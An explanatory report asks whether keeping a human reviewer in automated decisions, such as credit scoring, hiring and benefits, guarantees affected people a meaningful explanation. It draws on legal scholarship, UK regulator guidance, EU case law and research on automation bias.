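# Does a human in the loop guarantee a meaningful explanation of an automated decision?

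## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help people make, decisions about others, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, interview a job candidate or release a prisoner on parole. Some of these systems apply rules written by hand. Many now rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, and the patterns can be too intricate for anyone to follow. Lenders, employers and public bodies often keep a person involved, and governments often tell them to. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to more than forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement. This person, usually called the "human in the loop", may be a caseworker, a loan officer, a doctor, a judge or a recruiter. Here, "reviewer"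 refers to any of them.

Many people assume that if a person takes part in an automated decision, the person it affects will get a meaningful explanation of it. A meaningful explanation is a true account of the decision that is specific to the case and that the affected person can use to understand and challenge the outcome.

Few people defend the claim explicitly. More often they take it for granted. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes "human in the loop" as a comforting phrase that people repeat without asking whether the person can decide wisely when the model's output doesn't fit the situation. Specialists mostly reject a related claim, that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability (the ability to give people clear reasons for a system's output). When MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting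 Group put that claim to a panel of 30 experts in 2025 for *AI Explainability*, 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. The poll measured opinion, and it asked only about effective oversight. One panellist, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, allowed that explanation is sometimes impossible and that strong oversight and expertise then have to keep things on track. The claim at issue goes further than she does, since it treats the person as the source of the explanation.

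### Why people find it attractive

Part of the claim's appeal is that an applicant can ask a person "why?". *Definitions*, part of the guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, says that when a human makes a decision directly, "it is clear who the individual can go to" for an explanation, but that responsibility can be less clear when an AI system is involved. (The ICO has since marked this guidance as under review because Parliament changed the law in 2025.) The claim extends this observation from decisions that a human makes directly to decisions in which a human only takes part, and most of the difficulty lies in that extension.

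A human in the loop is also attractive because someone can be held responsible. An organisation can discipline a loan officer, and a court can question her. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. They also describe people who bear the blame with none of these, using M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge". The person blamed for a decision may therefore not know what happened.

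A reviewer can also speak to the applicant in ordinary words, answer follow-up questions and notice when her explanation is unclear. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want to understand decisions, relate to them and hear a justification from someone who can argue back. The regulator, the ICO, similarly reported in 2019 that most members of its citizen juries wanted explanations of AI decisions to resemble human explanations, at least where humans would usually give one. But Clyde argues that reviewers cannot satisfy this wish because their employers give them responsibility without power. His example is content moderation on social networks, where the system chooses which posts a moderator sees and the moderator ticks boxes that correspond to removal policies.

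A reviewer's presence may also affect how legitimate a decision seems. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision. Crootof and colleagues infer that adding a person could make a decision appear more legitimate whether or not that person gives accurate reasons. If they are right, the claim appeals to people partly for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

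### Who is in the loop

This report uses one invented case throughout. A woman applies to a lender for a loan. The lender's system gives her a score of 560, and the cut-off is 600. Three missed payments lowered her score by 55 points, so with a clean payment record she would have scored 615 and passed. A loan officer looks at the screen and confirms the refusal, and the applicant asks why she was refused.

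Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual who takes part in one particular decision that involves an algorithm. The loan officer qualifies, as do a doctor who chooses to consult a diagnostic tool and a pilot who shares the flying with an autopilot. Crootof and colleagues admit that the definition is misleading because it leaves out the people who earlier designed the system, selected its data and framed the question it answers. The omission matters a good deal for explanation. The person who decided that three missed payments should subtract 55 points, and that 600 should be the cut-off, may know more about why the applicant failed than the officer does, but isn't in the loop under this definition.

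The definition also doesn't require the reviewer to be good at her task. Someone who approves every output unread (rubber-stamping) still counts. Other scholars, and two of the three authors in their earlier work, have reserved the term for people with some meaningful influence. Crootof and colleagues deliberately chose the wider sense because lawmakers regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do their job. The wider sense is also the right one for testing the claim that human participation alone guarantees an explanation.

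Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" more narrowly. They say a person is *in* the loop if the process can produce no decision without her, and *on* the loop if it runs by default and she can only stop or change the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The officer is in the loop if the lender cannot refuse anyone until she signs off, even if her signature is routine. She is on the loop if refusals go out automatically unless she objects within ten minutes. Crootof and colleagues would count her as in the loop in both cases. Baum and Laux add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use her position effectively.

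*Decision support* is a system that gives a person a score, flag or recommendation to use in making a decision. The ICO describes a sequence in which a person considers the model's output alongside other information before a decision is made. A *solely automated decision*, by contrast, is defined in data protection law as one made without meaningful human involvement. Some legal rights to an explanation apply only to solely automated decisions. Since February 2026, the amended provisions on *Automated individual decisionmaking* (2018) have applied the same test of meaningful human involvement to law enforcement in the United Kingdom.

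What makes involvement meaningful? In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator gives a list that it does not present as complete. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
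- take account of the relevant data and factors.

A human reviewer should check every decision, since occasional spot checks leave some cases with no review. In one of the regulator's examples, a human resources manager is meaningfully involved because she reviews the data from a clocking-in system before she warns an employee about lateness. A bank that raises credit limits by algorithm, and has staff look at a case only when a customer complains, does not have meaningful human involvement.

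If the loan officer confirms refusals without reading the files, she is a human in the loop in Crootof and colleagues' sense, but the lender's decision is still solely automated in law. Even if she meets every item on the ICO's list, the list does not require her to tell the applicant anything, because its items concern her control over the decision. The ICO also warns that profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data, is often so complex that reviewers find it difficult to explain or challenge the outcome fully.

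### What the person is there to do

Organisations put people in the loop for many reasons besides explaining decisions. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles. A reviewer may correct the system's errors, take over when it breaks down, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry the responsibility. She may also serve as a token sign that somebody has done something about the risks, slow the process down, keep a job in human hands, or link the system and its users. One person often fills several of these roles at once.

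The role relevant to the claim is justifying the decision. Crootof and colleagues argue that this role matters for contestation, because someone facing a prison sentence or a dismissal needs reasons to decide whether to accept the decision or fight it. Ideally, they write, the reviewer would understand and explain the grounds for the algorithm's recommendation, as French administrative law requires. Otherwise her explanation is little more than a rationalisation, a plausible reason supplied afterwards that did not produce the decision.

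Each role has different requirements. To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must know how the machine reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, she only needs to be present. A lender can therefore equip its officer well for one role and leave her unable to do another. If it hires her to catch fraud and data-entry mistakes, and gives her an override button and a checklist, she may do that work very well without ever seeing the 55 points.

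Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud automatically. A later audit found that 93% of these automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. Reviewers seem to have played a corrective role, although the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. But both percentages measure accuracy, and a claimant whose case had been reviewed might still not have known why they were suspected.

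People can easily mistake a go-between who relays an automated decision for someone who can justify it. Crootof and colleagues borrow an example from Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, in which a clerk at a motor vehicle office answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk is human and available for questions, but she has no reasons to give for the decision.

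Research on oversight has tended to take the organisation's point of view, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues. The paper credits this research with finding a real problem, operators' over-reliance on machines, but objects that the studies usually leave aside whether the person affected by the decision can understand and question it.

### Six conditions

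For the applicant to get a meaningful explanation from the loan officer's involvement, all of the following have to hold.

1. The officer really decides, and does not simply pass on the system's result.
2. She knows why the score was low.
3. She knows her own reasons for confirming the refusal.
4. She can put those reasons into words.
5. Her employer and the law allow her to tell the applicant.
6. What she says is true, and the applicant can use it.

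Knowing why the score was low is different from knowing her own reasons for refusing. The officer may understand the scorecard perfectly but have refused because the applicant recently changed jobs. Or she may be sure that she refused because of the score but not know what produced it. The reasons behind the score and her own reasons can also be hard to separate. Baum and Laux point out that people in identical positions may differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system or through it. An officer who reads the file before she sees the score of 560 may form her own reasons. If she sees the score first, it may influence how she reads the file, making it harder for her to say which reasons are hers.

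An officer who does not really decide could sometimes still explain the decision. If she knows about the 55 points, she can pass that on as a spokeswoman for the system, and Crootof and colleagues are right that she doesn't need the power to change the outcome to do so. But the explanation then comes from her knowledge of the scorecard. Her signature on the refusal adds nothing to it, and a colleague at a help desk with the same printout could explain the decision just as well.

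A benefits system called Avola shows how easily several conditions can be undermined at once. According to a public register of algorithms, Avola only supports decisions, and caseworkers have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) treats this as a strong assumption and describes a scenario in which a caseworker approves a mistaken recommendation and someone loses a benefit she is entitled to. A participant in the study remarked that the register could not convey the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to write a report for quality assurance staff who check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified. This is conjecture, but if the office does work that way, caseworkers write out their reasons mainly when they disagree with the system, and a claimant they refuse on its recommendation is the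 least likely to have any human reasoning on file.

An explanation can also be true but unusable. The applicant can do nothing with "Your score was 560". If the officer tells her that three missed payments lowered her score by 55 points and that she fell 40 points short, she can check whether she missed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with the general point that an accurate account is not a meaningful explanation if its recipient cannot use it to contest, correct or object. The work adds that in India the recipient may be reading it in a second language on a basic phone.

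### "Guarantees" and "makes more likely"

A human in the loop guarantees a meaningful explanation only if the explanation follows in every case. There is no guarantee if even one condition for the explanation can fail while the person remains in the loop. This holds even if such failures are rare and most reviewers are careful and knowledgeable. For example, a diligent, well-trained and articulate officer cannot give a meaningful explanation if her employer forbids her to discuss scores.

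The number of conditions also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in nine out of ten cases where the earlier ones hold. All six would then hold in only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of cases. Nearly half of applicants would not get a meaningful explanation, even though each step looks reliable.

The weaker claim is that a meaningful explanation is more likely with a human reviewer than without one. Individual failures, however many, do not disprove it, because it compares two probabilities. Supporting it requires comparing human review with the alternative, which is usually another form of explanation rather than none. The lender could automatically send every refused applicant a letter giving her score, the cut-off and the points she lost for each missed payment. For a simple scorecard like this one, that letter might serve her better than a conversation with an officer who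 never saw the breakdown. For a system whose workings nobody can summarise in a letter, a reviewer who examined the case afresh might do better. The answer could differ between lending and medicine, or between two lenders.

A fair test has to compare what the officer said with what actually produced the refusal. Asking applicants whether they felt that someone had explained the decision to them is also inadequate. If a human's involvement makes a decision seem more legitimate regardless of the reasons given, we would expect applicants to be satisfied even when officers were guessing.

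## What makes an explanation meaningful

The loan officer could answer the applicant's "why?" by saying what lowered her score, why the lender thinks it right to refuse people with low scores, or how the scorecard works. People would ordinarily call any of these an explanation, but each answers a different question.

### Cause and justification

The cause of a decision is what produced it, while a justification consists of the reasons that would make it right. The missed payments caused the refusal, because without them the applicant would have passed. The lender's justification might be that people who have missed payments are more likely to miss others. Either can exist without the other. If the missed payments were a clerical error, the false record caused the refusal and nothing justified it. If an officer refused an applicant because she disliked his accent, she might still find a lending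 rule that would have supported the refusal.

*What's in the Box?* (2021), a study of European administrative law, argues that the law requires public bodies to justify their decisions, and that what caused a decision matters little. In its example, a Danish parent asks the municipality to replace earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The municipality refuses because the illness isn't "serious" under the statute. To explain the refusal properly, it has to name the illness, state what counts as serious and show why the illness doesn't qualify. Even an accurate description of the activity in the caseworker's brain, or of the circuits between her keyboard and the printer, wouldn't show the parent how the law led to a refusal. The study argues that an algorithm's mathematics is irrelevant for the same reason.

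In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) takes a similar view of credit scoring. He uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reaches a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). Nobody expects a judge to report every thought she had during the hearing. But a Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't justify her ruling merely by saying that an expert has decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

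An explanation can leave out neurons and still give causes, because causes can be described at many levels. Anyone can follow the causal statement "three missed payments lowered your score by 55 points." Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who says that his engine died because he forgot to press the clutch. His explanation is true even though it leaves out nearly all the physics. Leaving out details makes an explanation false only if those details affect which change would have altered the outcome.

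A justification unrelated to the cause of the decision may be a rationalisation. The laws described in *What's in the Box?* seem to guard against this. Danish authorities must give truthful reasons, German authorities must state the essential reasons that gave rise to the decision, and EU institutions must give the considerations that determined it. On this reading, officials must give the justification they actually acted on.

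### General accounts, particular cases and different audiences

A "global" explanation describes how a system works in general, while a "local" one describes why it reached a particular decision. Górski points out that the two can conflict. A model might give income half the weight across all its cases, even though credit history decided a particular one. An applicant in that case who was told only about the 50% would worry about income instead of credit history.

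Courts have disagreed about which kind of explanation people are entitled to. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wanted both a global explanation and an explanation of the individual decision. A global explanation helps someone who wants to know whether the lender applies the same rules to everyone, but it doesn't tell the loan applicant why she was refused.

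The right explanation also depends on who will use it. An auditor checking whether a scorecard disadvantages women needs the formula and thousands of results, while an applicant needs a few facts about herself. Górski argues that no single explanation can serve developers, auditors, bank analysts and customers, and that companies often give customers material designed for engineers. In research he worked on, lawyers weren't sure how to interpret texts in which software had marked the passages most relevant to its classification.

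### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and didn't have to tell her anything more.

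The company had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough. The company had given her no more information since the ruling, so CK sued again.

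The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what the company owed her, and it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data that the company had processed, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

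The expert also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK had received, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profiling the operator relied on treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court thought there were clear signs that the company's explanation was contrary to the facts.

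The Vienna court put its questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The judges held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. They reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use their GDPR rights to contest a solely automated decision and to express their point of view on it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

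The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula isn't enough by itself, because most people couldn't understand it, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been an adequate explanation. A detailed description of every step wouldn't be concise or intelligible enough either. But a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them.

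The judges also said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for a company to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. They did not require companies to use this method or say that it would always be enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on consumer law, nevertheless presents it as something companies must do.

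The words "actually applied" matter most here. If the profiling the operator used gave a different result from the "equal weighting" score that CK received, the company has to explain the difference. It can't satisfy the law by clearly explaining a calculation that didn't produce the refusal.

A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be balanced case by case. A judge may therefore see the whole formula and use it to check the plain account given to the customer. According to the consumer-law commentary, customers still have no direct right to the weightings.

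### Counterfactual explanations

The method the judges allowed resembles the one proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation states how a different fact would have changed the result. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and would have offered him one if his income had been £45,000.

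The lender refuses any applicant whose score is below a cut-off. A counterfactual is a second set of data, as close as possible to the applicant's own, that would score at or above the cut-off. In the loan example, the applicant's score is 560 and the cut-off is 600. Without the missed payments, the same file would score 615. The lender can find this out by changing the entry and running the system again. Nobody has to follow the calculation, so the method also works on systems too complex to understand.

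Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. The statement about missed payments serves the first two aims well but is less useful for the third, because the applicant can't go back and make the payments.

Most decisions have many counterfactuals, and the smallest change isn't always the most useful one to mention. Suppose the applicant can prove that two of the three missed payments are errors. If each lowered her score by the same amount, correcting two would add about 37 points and bring her to 597, so she would still fail. She couldn't have learned this from the statement about all three. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what those people can change.

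People can also read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 can't hurt her. With a complex model, either assumption could be wrong.

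Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach a card to their advice stating how far applicants can rely on it. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, includes advice to save 100 marks. It lists two caveats: the advice works only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job could alter the result. Few applicants would have guessed the first condition. The proposal makes the lender responsible for finding such conditions because it is better placed to do so.

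Pamuk makes a more basic objection in *Beyond Transparency*. She accepts that counterfactuals help people get what they want, but argues that they provide very little information and that people have to take it on authority. She imagines parents whom a child protection algorithm has rated high risk. If the authority told them they could keep their child by moving house or starting mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to obey, without being able to question why those steps mattered. Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems to the public instead, including how they distribute benefits and burdens.

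Her objection has less force for the loan applicant, who can compare the three missed payments with her bank statements. But it still applies in part, because the applicant can use the counterfactual to challenge the facts but can't tell from it whether 55 points is a fair penalty or why the cut-off is 600. To judge those, she needs a justification of the scorecard, which the loan officer may be no better able to give than the computer.

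### Why the law asks for reasons

Explanations also serve purposes that the applicant never sees. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law.

One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision itself. Officials who know they must give reasons tend to work more slowly and carefully, and to prefer decisions they can defend. Another purpose is due process, the requirement of fair procedure when someone's rights are at stake. People who know the reasons can prepare a better argument and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and a court has a record to review. Giving reasons also acknowledges human agency. It treats the affected person as someone owed an account, even when no appeal is possible, and the official as someone who acts for reasons. Finally, it supports the decision-maker's authority,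 because people more readily accept decisions that come with reasons.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine-generated explanations for ordinary people largely fail at the first three purposes and succeed at the fourth. This worries them because a convincing explanation can win acceptance for a bad decision. They cite research by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which people were more willing to comply with a computerised system's request when it came with a justification with no real content.

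The first part of their argument does favour human involvement. A loan officer might be more careful if she knows someone may later ask for her reasons, whereas an algorithm won't be. But this only helps if she thinks about the reasons before she decides. If she confirms the algorithm's refusal and composes the reasons afterwards, they can't have improved the decision.

Their argument about due process is weaker for a case like the applicant's, because it mainly concerns techniques that approximate a complex model and produce charts that lay people can't read. A list of points from a simple scorecard is exact, and most people can understand it. Humans can also pose the danger they see in the fourth purpose, since a friendly officer with a plausible story can persuade someone to accept a bad decision.

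*What's in the Box?* argues that when public bodies make decisions with the help of algorithms, they should meet the same legal standard for explanations that already applies to their officials. It compares Denmark, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, EU law and European human rights law, and finds that none requires complete transparency about how a decision was made. They generally require enough reasons for a person to understand the decision and challenge it. The reasons should be fuller when the effects are more serious or the official has more discretion. An authority that uses an algorithm would remain fully responsible for its decision and would have to answer questions in ordinary language. India takes the same approach, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In *Kranti Associates* (2010), its Supreme Court derived a duty to give reasons from natural justice,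 the basic rules of fair procedure, and this duty applies to administrative decisions regardless of what helped to make them.

An advantage of this position is that an authority can't lower the standard by buying software. Its weakness is in how *What's in the Box?* proposes to check that authorities meet the standard. In an "administrative Turing test", an official and a machine each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, then finalises the decision using whichever is more convincing and explains the outcome better. This could work well if she thinks the case through and adopts the reasons as her own, but she might just choose the better-written draft. The test would then reward persuasive explanations, which may have little to do with what decided the case.

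### Five replies to the loan applicant

To be meaningful, an explanation must be true, specific to the case and usable by the affected person. To be true, it must state what actually produced the decision, at a level of detail that doesn't mislead. Here is how five possible replies meet or fail these criteria, assuming that the officer looked at the score and confirmed the refusal without examining the rest of the file.

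| Reply | True? | Specific? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria." | Yes | No | No |
| "Your score was too low." | Yes | Barely | Barely |
| The scoring formula | Yes | Not without her data | By an expert |
| "I had concerns about affordability." | No | No | No, and it misleads her |
| "Without the three missed payments you would have scored 615 and passed." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

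The first reply is true of everyone the lender turns down. The applicant at least learns from the second that the score was the problem, so she knows what to ask about next, but that reply applies equally to everyone who scores below 600.

The formula is the most complete of the five explanations, and an auditor would choose it. To use it, the applicant would need to know which data the lender had entered for her and do the calculation herself. She might manage that with a short table of points but almost certainly not with a complex formula, which is why the Court of Justice held that handing one over isn't enough.

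The fourth reply sounds the most human, but it wrongly suggests that the officer looked at the applicant's finances and made a judgement. In fact, her score was low because of missed payments. She might spend months cutting her spending while an error in her payment record went uncorrected. "Your score was too low" would have helped her more. If the officer had examined her income and outgoings and refused her because of them, the reply would be true, but she would still need to know which figures had worried the officer.

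The fifth reply is much better than the others because the applicant can check it against her own records, although it doesn't justify the 55 points or tell her how to qualify next year.

A computer could print the fifth reply on every such refusal letter. An officer who sees only the number 560 couldn't give that reply, however kind and articulate she was, and she might well give the fourth. In another case, the computer could print "you did not meet our criteria" while the officer opens the file and finds the missed payments.

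Even the fifth reply explains the refusal, and not just the score, only if the officer would have approved the applicant at 615.

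## Whether the person really makes the decision

One way to test whether the loan officer made the decision is to keep the applicant's score at 560 and change the rest of the file, for example by adding a letter from the applicant's bank admitting that it recorded the missed payments by mistake. An officer who reads the file would consider the letter, but one who looks only at the score would still refuse the loan, as she would for anyone at 560. Nothing else in the file can then be her reason for refusing.

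The second officer is rubber-stamping. She may have a good reason, such as that the scorecard is usually right, but it is a reason to trust the scorecard, and it is the same for everyone she refuses. If the applicant asks why they were refused, she can honestly say only that the score was too low. She would have to get anything more specific from the scorecard or make it up.

Many reviewers fall somewhere in between. An officer might skim each file for typing errors and otherwise follow the score. Her only reason of her own would then be that she saw no typing errors. That explains why she didn't step in, but almost nothing about why the applicant failed.

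### What employers believed about their hiring tools

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked voluntarily to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, about how they automate hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who use automated hiring tools are probably making solely automated decisions. Most of the employers thought they weren't. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that they regarded their tools as decision support, mainly because they believed their staff were meaningfully involved.

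The tools commonly give each candidate a "fit" score, based on application forms or skills tests and on how much weight the recruiter gives to qualities such as adaptability. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when a job attracted many applicants. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom of the ranking.

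In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, may review some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button herself. So she really decides about some candidates but not others. She can give a red candidate no reason beyond the colour, though she could tell a green candidate what counted against him at the next stage.

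The ICO's findings are limited because it was not conducting an audit or an investigation, and it did not say what share of rejections nobody had properly reviewed. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also differ from those who don't. The ICO does cite a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

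Organisations' own accounts of their oversight are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, quotes government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, 67% said they did significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The assessment also says that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and suggests this is because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings give a reason to doubt that explanation, since employers there described their tools as decision support and were often wrong.

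### What the regulator counts as deciding

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 sets out criteria for meaningful involvement that cover a reviewer's influence, authority, training and use of the relevant data. The reviewer must also act before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. Therefore, neither the analyst who chose the lender's cut-off of 600 nor the clerk who entered the applicant's salary was meaningfully involved in refusing her.

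Giving a reviewer authority and training doesn't ensure that she reads the material. The manager in the case study could see the red candidates' answers and had learned that she should review everyone, but she didn't consider the answers. An outsider would find this failure hard to detect, because a rejection looks the same on the dashboard whether she thought for ten minutes or only glanced. The ICO's draft says that organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved, which would help if the record showed more than a name and a time.

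The ICO has yet to publish the final guidance. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026 and in July still listed the guidance as at the drafting stage, with publication due in "Winter 2026". The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described in November as forthcoming.

### Why reviewers go along with the system

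Workload is the simplest cause. Suppose the loan officer has 120 recommended refusals to review in an eight-hour day, or four minutes for each. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, she can read at most 48 and must confirm the other 72 on the score alone. She can't solve this by being more conscientious. The lender could hire more officers, but it probably bought the scorecard to save their time. The ICO likewise observes that employers buy recruitment tools partly to reduce human labour.

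Reviewers also trust the system too much. "Automation bias" is the tendency to defer to an automated system and so examine a case less carefully. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of error it causes. A person may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or may follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. An officer who confirmed the refusal with the bank's letter in front of her would be making the second kind of error. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. In London, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

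Deferring to the system is sometimes sensible, however. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. The combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where it wasn't. A lender whose scorecard predicts defaults better than its officers do therefore has a good reason to discourage them from interfering. This might make its decisions more accurate, but its officers would have fewer reasons of their own to give applicants.

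Green thinks reviewers are in an almost impossible position. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, especially if the reviewer can't see how the algorithm produced it.

Some reviewers can't change a decision even if they disagree with it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 over software it used between 2018 and 2022. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) explains that the software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud or when ratings fell too low. The case began with complaints by 171 drivers in France. The authority concluded that no person was meaningfully involved,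 and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority accepted that Uber could have people review deactivations, but said that the review must be effective and able to change the result, and found that Uber's was not.

Uber has appealed and strongly disagrees with the findings, and the authority says the company has since changed its practices. Still, the requirement that a review be able to change the result matters for explanation too. An employee who answers a deactivated driver's complaint but can't restore his account may be able to read him his ratings, which would be useful to him. But she can't explain why she judged them bad enough to deactivate him, because she didn't make that decision.

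A reviewer who has the power to disagree may be afraid to use it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. Reviewers can feel pressure even without a formal penalty. If the loan officer approves someone with a score of 560 who then stops paying, her manager can see who made the exception, but if she refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody will find out, because the lender never made the loan.

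Agreeing with the system isn't always safe for the reviewer either. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, the companies behind the technology and the city's police chief blamed the people who had used it, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But a wrongful arrest is much more visible than a wrongly refused loan.

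### Policies that take oversight for granted

Governments have nonetheless built many rules on the assumption that a person can supervise an algorithm. Green examined 41 laws, proposed laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms from around the world, and sorted them by what they asked of people:

| Approach | Policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer may be enough to avoid the restriction |
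| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People defer to algorithms, or override them for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't improve decisions |

He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the supervision the policies require. Second, because the policies make everyone feel safer, they help agencies adopt poor algorithms and blame front-line staff for the results. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" subject to human review.

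Green's evidence mostly concerns whether human involvement makes decisions more accurate or fairer, and not all of it bears on who decides. American judges regularly override risk assessment tools, often to detain people the tools recommended releasing. Studies have also found that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green rightly counts this against human oversight. But these judges are making the decisions themselves, even if they may be deciding badly and for reasons they wouldn't care to state.

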